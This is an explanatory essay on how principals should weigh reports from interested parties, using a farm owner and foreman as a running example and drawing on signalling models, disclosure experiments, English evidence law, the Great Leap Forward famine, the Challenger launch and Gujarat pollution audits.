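When the foreman's bias *b* is 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is below the limit of 1, but three give 1.2, so he can use only two. With a bias of 0.05 he can use three messages, and with 0.01 he can use seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two messages are too many, because 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1 equals 1. The owner then learns nothing from the foreman's letters, although he still agrees with her that better years deserve better ratings.

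Vague letters can still be valuable. If the owner rated every year 0.5, her expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce it by 63%, to about 0.031. The foreman's expected loss falls by the same amount, so he also benefits from being believable. The owner learns more from bad news, as she does with the foreman who has a share in the bonus, because "poor year" covers 30% of the scale and "good year" covers 70%.

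The model is more pessimistic than real life in one respect. In it, a foreman who always wanted the highest possible rating, whatever the facts, could not credibly say anything. The interested foreman in the earlier example wants roughly that, but his praise still carries a little information because he sometimes admits that a manager is bad, perhaps out of honesty or fear of being found out. Cain similarly observes that Sobel and Crawford assumed purely selfish people, while real professionals also want to live up to the norms of their profession. He also notes that they didn't analyse a recipient who is unsure of the reporter's incentives. An owner who can see the foreman's contract but not his friendships is usually in that position.

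### When silence is bad news

When the information is hard, the foreman can hide a document but cannot invent one. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economists Grossman and Milgrom began the study of this case in separate papers in 1981. They concluded that if the owner is sceptical enough, a foreman who cares only about looking good will show her nearly everything. This is known as the unravelling argument.

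Suppose the harvest is equally likely to be 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 sacks, and the grain merchant gives the foreman a receipt showing the amount. The owner knows he has the receipt, but he can choose whether to send it to her. If she took silence to mean an average harvest of 300 sacks, he would send the receipt whenever it showed 400 or 500. Silence would then mean 100, 200 or 300 sacks, with an average of 200, so he would also send a receipt for 300. That leaves 100 and 200, with an average of 150, so he would also send a receipt for 200. Only a foreman with the worst harvest has no reason to send the receipt, so the owner can conclude from his silence that the harvest was 100 sacks.

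In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the relevant facts and the reporter's preferences, may not need competing reporters. For someone who is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. It can reduce the need for sophistication if the reporters' interests are sufficiently opposed, unlike those of a foreman and bookkeeper who share a bonus.

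The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The owner must be able to verify the receipt, and sending it must be almost no trouble for the foreman. She must know that such a receipt exists, or she won't notice that it is missing. She must also know which way he is biased, since a foreman who wanted the manager dismissed would hide good harvests instead of bad ones. Finally, she must assume the worst when he is silent. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, call this last requirement extreme scepticism.

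Unravelling also fails if the foreman might have no receipt. Suppose there is an even chance that the merchant never gave him one, whatever the size of the harvest, and that he cannot prove he lacks it. The owner can no longer treat silence as proof of a bad year, because a foreman with no receipt is silent too. Her best estimate after silence is about 257 sacks. A foreman with a receipt for 300 or more will therefore send it, while one with a receipt for 100 or 200 will withhold it and appear to have none.

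This estimate has to be consistent with what the foreman does. He has no receipt with probability 0.5, and his average harvest is then 300 sacks. He has a receipt for 100 or 200 sacks with probability 0.2, and the average is then 150. The average over all silent foremen is (0.5 × 300 + 0.2 × 150)/0.7, or about 257, so he gains by hiding a receipt only if it shows less than that. If the probability of having no receipt falls to 0.1, the same calculation gives about 171 sacks, and only a foreman whose receipt shows the worst harvest hides it.

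The owner can therefore learn more by leaving the foreman fewer excuses. If she arranges for the merchant to issue a receipt for every load, she can be much more suspicious when a receipt is missing. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) defined what it means to expect the reporter to have more evidence, and showed that a change in the recipient's beliefs about that evidence makes her more sceptical after every message exactly when she comes to expect more of it in this sense.

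Good news from elsewhere can make people less suspicious of a reporter's silence than they should be. *When Public Signals Backfire* describes a laboratory experiment in which recipients saw anything the reporter disclosed, as well as a public signal correlated with the reporter's private information. Reporters disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and recipients who got no disclosure guessed closer to the signal. The signal could leave recipients less informed than they would have been without it, and the loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate. On the farm, the foreman would know that newspaper reports of a fine harvest across the county might persuade the owner not to worry about a missing receipt.

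Even when the foreman sends hard evidence, the owner needs to know what he chose it from. Suppose that each field does well 70% of the time under a good manager and 30% of the time under a bad one, independently of the others, and that the foreman sends receipts for three good fields. If the farm has only three fields, the chance that all three do well is 34% under a good manager and about 3% under a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is nearly 13. If the farm has twelve fields and he picked the best three, he could almost always find three good ones under a good manager, but he could also do so about 75% of the time under a bad one. The ratio is then only about 1.3, which makes three genuine receipts worth slightly less than the interested foreman's unsupported praise, so the owner should choose the fields herself.

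### People discount too little

These calculations describe an owner who allows fully for the foreman's interest. Experiments suggest that most people allow too little for it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver had to act on what the sender revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

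How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback on their decisions. The absent owner gets hardly any feedback, because she may never learn what the foreman didn't write to her about.

People could fail to discount a report because nobody has told them about the reporter's interest, and the usual remedy is to make the reporter declare it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that this can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01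 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also gave private estimates and earned more when these were accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers suggested with what they believed.

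| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest hidden | Conflict of interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

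Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Their average suggestion rose by $4.00, but the gap between their suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, and that change was not statistically significant. The estimators' average error rose by 30%. They also earned less per round with disclosure, $1.25 compared with $1.59, though this difference just missed statistical significance.

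Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The estimators' difficulty resembles anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

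People in the coin experiment generally underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes happened to bring them closer to the truth. An estimator who sensibly discounted a suspicious suggestion could therefore end up further from the right answer. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses were worse because they were more scattered, with errors in both directions.

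Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by using houses in Pittsburgh. It had 261 participants, who kept the same partner for four rounds. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 when they kept this hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Advisers again exaggerated more after a disclosure, even though their partners could later compare the suggestions with the real sale prices.

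Later work supports disclosure's effect on advisers better than its effect on the people they advise. In 2019, Sah, who has also published with Cain and Loewenstein, replicated the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), which also used house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the recipients' estimates, accuracy or discounting, and noted that the original study had found little or none either. When she combined both studies' results, however, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

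The effect of disclosure on advisers also depends on whether they face consequences for bad advice. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the 2005 result, but found that it shrank or reversed when advisers gained experience and could build a reputation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) objects that advisers in the original experiment faced no other pressure to be honest. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the audience could punish bad advice.

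Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and many advisers went outside it, so feedback could expose them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalised once the investor chose to impose sanctions. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is fair. Disclosure should work better for the foreman's claims about the barn roof, which a visitor can inspect, than for his opinion of the manager's judgement, which he may sincerely hold.

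The owner should therefore not assume that she will read the foreman's letters correctly just because he has told her about his bonus. She could write down how much his praise is worth before she opens the envelope, so that the letter can't influence her estimate. She should also consider that the disclosure may have changed his behaviour. If he now praises 85% of bad managers instead of 70%, his praise should raise her confidence to 54%, not 58%.

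### Excluding interested witnesses

An owner who doesn't trust herself to discount the foreman's praise could refuse to read his letters. This would protect her in some decisions and hurt her in others. Suppose a bonus paid to a good manager gains the farm £1,000, through better work the next year, and a bonus paid to a bad one wastes £3,000. She should then pay only if she is more than 75% sure that the manager is good. If she mistakes the interested foreman's praise for neutral praise, she will be 82% sure and will pay. Over the 200 farms, owners who made this mistake would pay 98 good managers and 70 bad ones, and lose £112,000 overall. Owners who ignored the letters, or who discounted the praise and were only 58% sure, would pay nobody and lose nothing.

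If a bonus to a bad manager wastes only £1,000, even the credulous owners gain £28,000 overall, because they pay more good managers than bad ones. Owners who ignored the letters would break even on average, whether they paid everyone or nobody. Excluding such reports therefore makes the most sense when the principal is likely to believe them and wrongly believing one would do a lot of harm. A principal who discounts the letter correctly loses only time by reading it.

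Under the common law, English courts long refused to hear testimony from the parties to a case or from anyone else with even a small direct financial interest in the result. Judges feared that such witnesses would lie under oath and that juries would believe them. Friendship and most family ties did not disqualify a witness, though the jury could take them into account. Despite the usual rule against hearsay, courts could also admit a dead person's statement if it had been contrary to that person's own financial interest.

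The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked the exclusions in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He thought courts should hear witnesses who had an interest in the outcome but examine their testimony with suspicion. Excluding them often silenced the people who knew most about a dispute, and someone with a good claim could lose because the only witness stood to gain a few pounds.

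The Evidence Act 1843 removed the bar on witnesses with an interest in the outcome. According to its preamble, those who decide a case should have full information about the facts and judge for themselves how far to believe each witness. The Act still barred the parties and their spouses from testifying. Parliament let parties testify in most civil cases in 1851 and gave defendants in criminal cases a general right to testify on oath in 1898.

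A court is better equipped than the owner to discount an interested report. Opposing lawyers can cross-examine an interested witness in front of the jury and call other witnesses to contradict him, while the owner has only a letter. As a compromise, she could accept the foreman's receipts and counts but disregard his recommendation about the bonus, which is the part she is least able to check and he has most reason to distort.

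### Whether discounting is an ad hominem fallacy

The foreman might object that the owner is attacking him instead of answering what he wrote. A person commits the ad hominem fallacy when they reject a claim or argument because of an irrelevant fact about whoever made it. If the manager did save the harvest, that is true no matter who benefits from saying so.

The objection is right about arguments the owner can assess for herself. Suppose the foreman argues that the manager must have sown the wheat on time, because the seed merchant delivered in September and a neighbour saw the field green in October. She can check both facts and decide whether the conclusion follows. The foreman's bonus is irrelevant to both questions, but it gives her a reason to ask what he left out.

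His unsupported word is different, because then the evidence is that he said it. That evidence is weaker the more likely he was to say the same thing if it were false, and his bonus makes this more likely. When the owner takes the bonus into account, she is judging the strength of her evidence, as she would if she learned that he had written about a field he couldn't see from the road.

She would commit the fallacy if she concluded that the manager must be bad because an interested foreman praised him. In the example, the foreman's praise still raises her confidence that the manager is good from 50% to 58%. If he praised every manager, good or bad, her confidence would stay at 50%. His interest alone can make his praise worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the praise evidence that the manager is bad. Praise would lower her confidence only if the foreman praised bad managers more often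 than good ones, perhaps because he writes warmly only when there is something to cover up. She would need evidence of that from his earlier letters.

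## What is lost as reports pass up an organisation

On a larger farm, much of the foreman's letter to the owner would be second-hand. A shepherd finds the dead sheep and tells the head shepherd, who tells the foreman, who writes to the owner. Each reporter has a stake, and each one after the shepherd knows only what the person below chose to mention. A company or a ministry has a longer chain, and everyone in the middle of it reports on the people below and is also an agent of the people above. A district manager who passes on bad news about a farm is also passing on bad news about her own district.

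### How small distortions compound

Suppose a report of a 100-sack harvest passes up through five levels, and each adds 10% to the figure it receives. The figure rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161 sacks. Each exaggeration is small, but the owner believes the harvest was 61% bigger than it was. Omissions can do more damage. If each of six levels passes on half the information it receives, the owner gets (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the original information, which is under 2%.

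The economist Gordon Tullock described this cumulative loss in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs developed the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson applied it to orders travelling down a company. If each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above intended, the losses compound with each added level. He used this to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

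The simple multiplication assumes that every level distorts by the same proportion and in the same direction, and that nobody corrects the errors. If each level were equally likely to add or subtract 10%, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after five levels would be about 22%. The calculation for omissions also assumes that all information is equally useful, but a good summary can drop half the words in a report without losing anything the owner needs.

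People don't usually choose at random what to drop. Suppose the lowest level records 64 pieces of good news and 64 of bad, and each of six levels passes on all the good news but only half the bad. The owner then receives 64 good items and one bad one. Every item is true, and no one hid more than half the problems they heard about.

An owner who knew that five levels had each added 10% could divide the final figure by 1.61 to get the true harvest. She is more likely to know only that each level adds between nothing and 20%. A report of 161 sacks could then mean any harvest from 65 to 161, because her uncertainty compounds at each level, as the distortion does.

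### Ambition and trust

In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read tested whether ambitious people tell their superiors less about their problems. He studied 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors in three companies. He measured how strongly each subordinate wanted promotion and how closely each pair agreed about which problems gave the subordinate most difficulty. The more ambitious the subordinate, the less the pair agreed. The link was stronger when the subordinate did not trust the superior.

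Read took disagreement as a sign of inaccurate communication, but a superior who doesn't listen would also produce disagreement. His study also could not show that ambition caused the silence. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts had more control in the three laboratory experiments reported in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974). Participants played members of an organisation and decided which items to send to a superior, a subordinate or a colleague. The items varied in importance and in how favourable they were. The direction affected what participants sent, and they were readier to send favourable information upwards. Those who distrusted the superior held back unfavourable information even when it was important.

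Participants in a laboratory have no career at risk, so the experiments probably understate how much ambition distorts reports at work. But the experiments do separate distrust from the MUM effect, the general reluctance to pass on bad news, because people passed on the same bad news more readily when they trusted the recipient.

### Yes men

A subordinate may also report what the superior already believes. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why, using a model in which a superior has no objective measure of a subordinate's work and must judge it by comparing his findings with her own opinion. If they are close, she concludes that he investigated carefully. This is sensible as long as he doesn't know her opinion, because his best guess at it is then his best guess at the truth. Once he has some idea of her opinion, he does better by moving his report towards it.

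Suppose the farm's owner expects a harvest of 500 sacks and pays the foreman more when his estimate is close to hers. He has inspected the fields and expects 300, but he gathers from her letters that she expects about 520. If he gives equal weight to his own estimate and his guess at hers, he will report 410.

An owner who understood this could partly correct for it by doubling his report and subtracting her own estimate, which gives 320 sacks. The remaining error of 20 comes from his slightly wrong guess about her opinion, and she cannot remove it. Such guesses are too low as often as too high, so her estimate would be less precise but not biased. If the foreman simply wrote down what he thought she believed, she would learn nothing about the harvest.

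The owner could get an honest report by paying the foreman the same whatever he wrote, but he would then have less reason to inspect the fields. Prendergast showed that this conflict between honesty and effort can make it worthwhile for a firm to give up performance pay. A less drastic precaution is for the owner to keep her estimate to herself until the foreman has given his.

### The Great Leap Forward

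In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and industrial output quickly. The famine of 1959–61 followed. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) argues that false reports from local officials contributed to the famine and delayed relief.

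The central government learned about harvests from provincial officials, who learned about them from officials below them, and it judged them all partly by the figures they supplied. Mao had made it plain that he opposed caution. In 1958 he forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, senior colleagues who had argued for slower industrialisation, to confess their mistakes in public. The leader of Henan province lost his post for being too cautious, while Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao, joined the Politburo.

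Local officials then competed to announce record yields, which people called "sputniks". In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming about 64. Even today a good rice crop yields around 10 tonnes per hectare, but the record claimed for rice rose from about 24 in July to about 450 in September.

Fan and colleagues list the grain harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 alongside later corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes but had harvested about 12 million. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its harvest by 13%. The reported harvests add up to 417 million tonnes, and the corrected ones to 186 million.

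Leaders in Beijing knew the figures were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million, so even Tan's worst case was 88% too high. The distortion did not build up evenly, although five levels each adding about 13.5% could have produced an error of that size. Some of the wildest claims came from communes at the bottom, and officials were trying to beat each other's records as well as satisfy the level above.

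Some officials still had the real figures. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national statistics bureau, advised its provincial directors to report whatever would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later.

#### From false harvests to real quotas

The state banned private grain sales and bought grain from the villages at prices it set. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that local officials had to hand over 80–90% of any surplus, so the amount depended on the harvest they reported. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes, needs 80 to live on, and must give up 85% of its surplus. If its officials report the true harvest, the village gives up 17 tonnes and keeps 83. If they report 150 tonnes, the apparent surplus is 70, so the village gives up nearly 60 and keeps about 40, half of what it needs.

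Officials who had boasted about their harvests could not admit a shortage without revealing that their earlier claims were false. Many of these officials accused farmers of hiding grain, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

In 1959 grain output fell by 15%, yet the state took more grain than the year before. (Fan and colleagues' preliminary draft gives the increase as 10% in one place and 14.5% in another.) The government also acted as if it had grain to spare. Mao had proposed resting some of the land, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports were 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and 2.66 million in 1960.

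Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves. Some months later they replied that it was under control, although it had become worse. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao criticising the false harvest reports, but his letter did not mention famine. Mao purged him, which gave other officials another reason to keep quiet.

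In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders covered up the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about the deaths in late October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate in the provinces and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent about two months in his home area of Hunan in early 1961. On earlier tours, national leaders had seen only what local officials arranged.

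Systematic relief began in 1961, about two years after the famine spread across the country. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, the state took less from the villages, and deaths fell to about 2 million. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government began sending urban workers back to their villages, but they agree that large shipments of grain to the countryside came only in 1961.

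#### Testing what Beijing knew

No document can fully establish what Mao and his colleagues believed, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and provincial officials decided how much to sell back to the villages. If both knew about the hunger, both should have responded to it.

The study used provincial records from 1954 to 1966. In 1954, a year of severe floods, Beijing took about 0.28 tonnes less grain from a province for each tonne its harvest fell below the usual level. Beijing made no significant reduction in 1959 or 1960, and in 1961 the reduction was 0.12 tonnes per tonne of shortfall. Provincial officials, by contrast, were already sending more grain back to the villages in 1959, about 0.15 tonnes for each tonne of shortfall. Three other measures of the famine, based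 on deaths and births, gave a broadly similar pattern.

This is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the shortages by 1959. It is weaker evidence that Beijing didn't, because a government can know about a famine and fail to act. Fan and colleagues reply that the peasants were Mao's political base and that he eventually reversed his policies, but those are arguments about his motives. Also, in 1958 Beijing began fixing each province's transfers based on 1957 levels, so the transfers would not respond to a bad harvest even if Beijing knew about it. The rules allowed exceptions for a catastrophe, so the lack of exceptions still needs explaining, but ignorance is only one possible reason.

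#### The case for inflexible quotas

Meng and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not depend on local officials deceiving Beijing. They calculate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, the countryside had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and about 1,900 for heavy work and healthy children. If there was enough food on average, some areas must have had far too little while others had more than they needed.

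They also found that provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, which was not true in other years. They attribute this to inflexible quotas, which the state set in advance from past harvests and which took a larger share from productive areas.

Suppose the state expects a harvest of 300 kg of grain per person in one province and 400 kg in another. It plans to leave 200 kg per person in each, so it sets quotas of 100 kg and 200 kg. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, to 225 kg and 300 kg. If the quotas stay the same, the less productive province keeps 125 kg per person and the more productive one keeps only 100 kg. The more productive province therefore has the worse famine, even if everyone reported the expected harvest honestly.

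Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. To guard against false statistics, they repeated their main analysis with harvests estimated from weather, soil and other data that officials were unlikely to have manipulated. Their claim that the countryside had plenty of food on average is less well supported. In He and Wu's county records, average supplies during the famine were below 165 kg per person a year, or roughly 1,600 calories a day by Meng and colleagues' conversion.

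Fan and colleagues object that the quotas had not been so rigid before. After the floods of 1954, for instance, the state cut the amount of grain it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tonnes. By their account, provinces with falling harvests generally gave up less grain in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that the system could adjust when Beijing had accurate information.

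Inflexible quotas explain why the most productive provinces suffered most, which false reports alone do not. But quotas don't explain why the government planted less grain and exported more of it, which makes sense if the leaders believed in a surplus. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, also blame the government's wishful expectation that collective farms would be far more productive, a mistake the leaders could have made without false reports from below. The explanations also reinforce each other. A quota based on an expected harvest does more harm when officials have inflated the expectation, and false reports go uncorrected for longer when nobody has to revise the quota after the harvest.

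#### Ambition or fear

If officials filed false reports because they had something to gain, those with more to gain should have falsified more. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had much to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternate members handed over about 3% more excess grain. Kung and Chen linked this to about 1.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people, and attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to political rank.

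These figures are no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review's editors warned in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura – Expression of Concern* that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) revisited the question by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two kinds of member. He found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the average gap between the two groups. This design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, and his study measures grain taken from farmers, not the accuracy of reports.

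He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition. In 1957 the party began purging alleged "rightists", many of them officials, and criticising the grain policy was one of the main grounds for accusation. Using records from about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that where the purge had more victims, officials were later more likely to exaggerate harvests, and exaggerated them by more. They estimate that famine-year death rates were about 8% higher in a county with 226 victims than in one with 55. Earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain provide a useful comparison, because they should also predict the famine if violent counties were simply worse governed. The study is still a draft, and county histories often leave out victims. Even so, it gives firmer support than Kung and Chen's article to the view that officials' personal stakes affected what they told Beijing.

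### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. A presidential commission led by the former secretary of state William Rogers investigated the accident and published its report that June.

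The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote an appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

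Feynman reported that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the risk of a space shuttle main engine failure at about 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. Slight understatement at each level could hardly have caused so large a difference. Even if each level had halved the risk reported to it, turning 1 in 300 into 1 in 100,000 would have taken about eight levels. The managers' figure seems to have come from elsewhere. Feynman quoted an official argument that a spacecraft with people on board must be very close to certain of success, which assumes what the estimate should have tested.

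The engineers' objections to the launch itself stopped being passed up at identifiable points. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, reported to project managers at Marshall, who reported to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, who reported to the head of space flight at NASA's headquarters. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

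Marshall's managers challenged this strongly, and Thiokol asked for a private discussion. There, the company's general manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four senior managers then decided to recommend launching, without asking the engineers to vote. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, had argued against launching to the end. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

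At the next level, Marshall's managers accepted the new recommendation and did not tell Houston or headquarters about the argument. The people who made the final decision didn't know that the manufacturer had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected, so they couldn't consider the objection, however honest or careful they were.

The engineers had also weakened their own case by concentrating their charts on flights with damaged seals. One of those flights had taken place in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked doubtful. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

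*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that engineers and managers both gradually came to accept damaged seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely, and that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, much of the distortion was sincere bias, and penalties for lying would not have prevented it. But Marshall's managers knew about the engineers' objection. If they had been required to pass on every objection from a contractor, even those they disagreed with, the people deciding would have heard it.

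### What a principal can do

A principal should first find out how many levels a report has passed through. For any important claim, she can ask who saw the event, whom that person told, and what each later person added or removed. She should pay most attention to levels where the claim affects how someone's own performance is judged. Removing levels can reduce the distortion. If each level adds 10%, three levels inflate a figure by 33% and five inflate it by 61%. But a flatter organisation gives each remaining manager more people to supervise, and a manager with 40 subordinates may leave more out of her summaries than one with eight.

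She can also read some of the original reports. Suppose one in ten describes a problem that the final summary omits. If she reads 20 chosen at random, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one such report. She has to choose the reports herself, as with the receipts for individual fields. Xue's statisticians had kept the true figures for anyone who asked, so Beijing might have learned more by requesting the originals than by requesting another summary.

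Finally, she can talk to people several levels down, as Feynman did when he asked engineers for their own estimates. Liu Shaoqi learned more by staying in one area for weeks than other leaders did on official tours. She should choose whom to meet and see them without their managers present. Outsiders often cannot insist on this, and AI companies can limit which staff their evaluators talk to. Even if she has free access, people may not trust a stranger enough to be frank on the first visit.

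If a principal bypasses managers, employees may take every disagreement straight to her, and when she acts on one complaint, she may know less about its background than the manager she has overruled. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Guido Friebel and Michael Raith, 2004) argues that bypassing managers can also affect hiring. If capable subordinates can show the principal how good they are, their manager may fear being replaced by one of them, and so prefer to hire people who are no threat. A principal can reduce these problems by visiting every department routinely, so that a visit does not imply suspicion, and by using the conversations to ask questions, not to give orders. She should also let the manager respond before she acts on what she hears, without revealing who told her.

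## Choosing, paying and auditing the reporter

So far the absent owner has had to rely on a foreman who shares the bonus. She could also change who picks her reporter, who pays him, and whether anyone repeats his measurements. Economists tried all three changes together on the auditors who measure factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. They could compare an auditor's figure with an independent measurement from the same chimney or drain. The owner can rarely check a letter this way.

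### The old system in Gujarat

Gujarat's Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An outside auditor visited each plant in three seasons each year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the Board. The Board was the principal, the plant the agent and the auditor the reporter, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

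*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

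Judging by the prices, the rules didn't seem to be working. Three visits with full laboratory tests cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) at a textile plant. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. The plants' owners went to court to end the audits, arguing that the Board ignored them, and lost.

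A bad reading could still be expensive for a plant. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off utilities at least once at about a tenth of the plants in the study. Plants therefore had good reason to want lenient auditors, which gave auditors who wanted repeat business good reason to be lenient.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one.

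Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. The fee covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days later. An independent repeat measurement made to test the reporter is called a back-check. The auditors knew that back-checks could happen, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could never audit these plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for this work.

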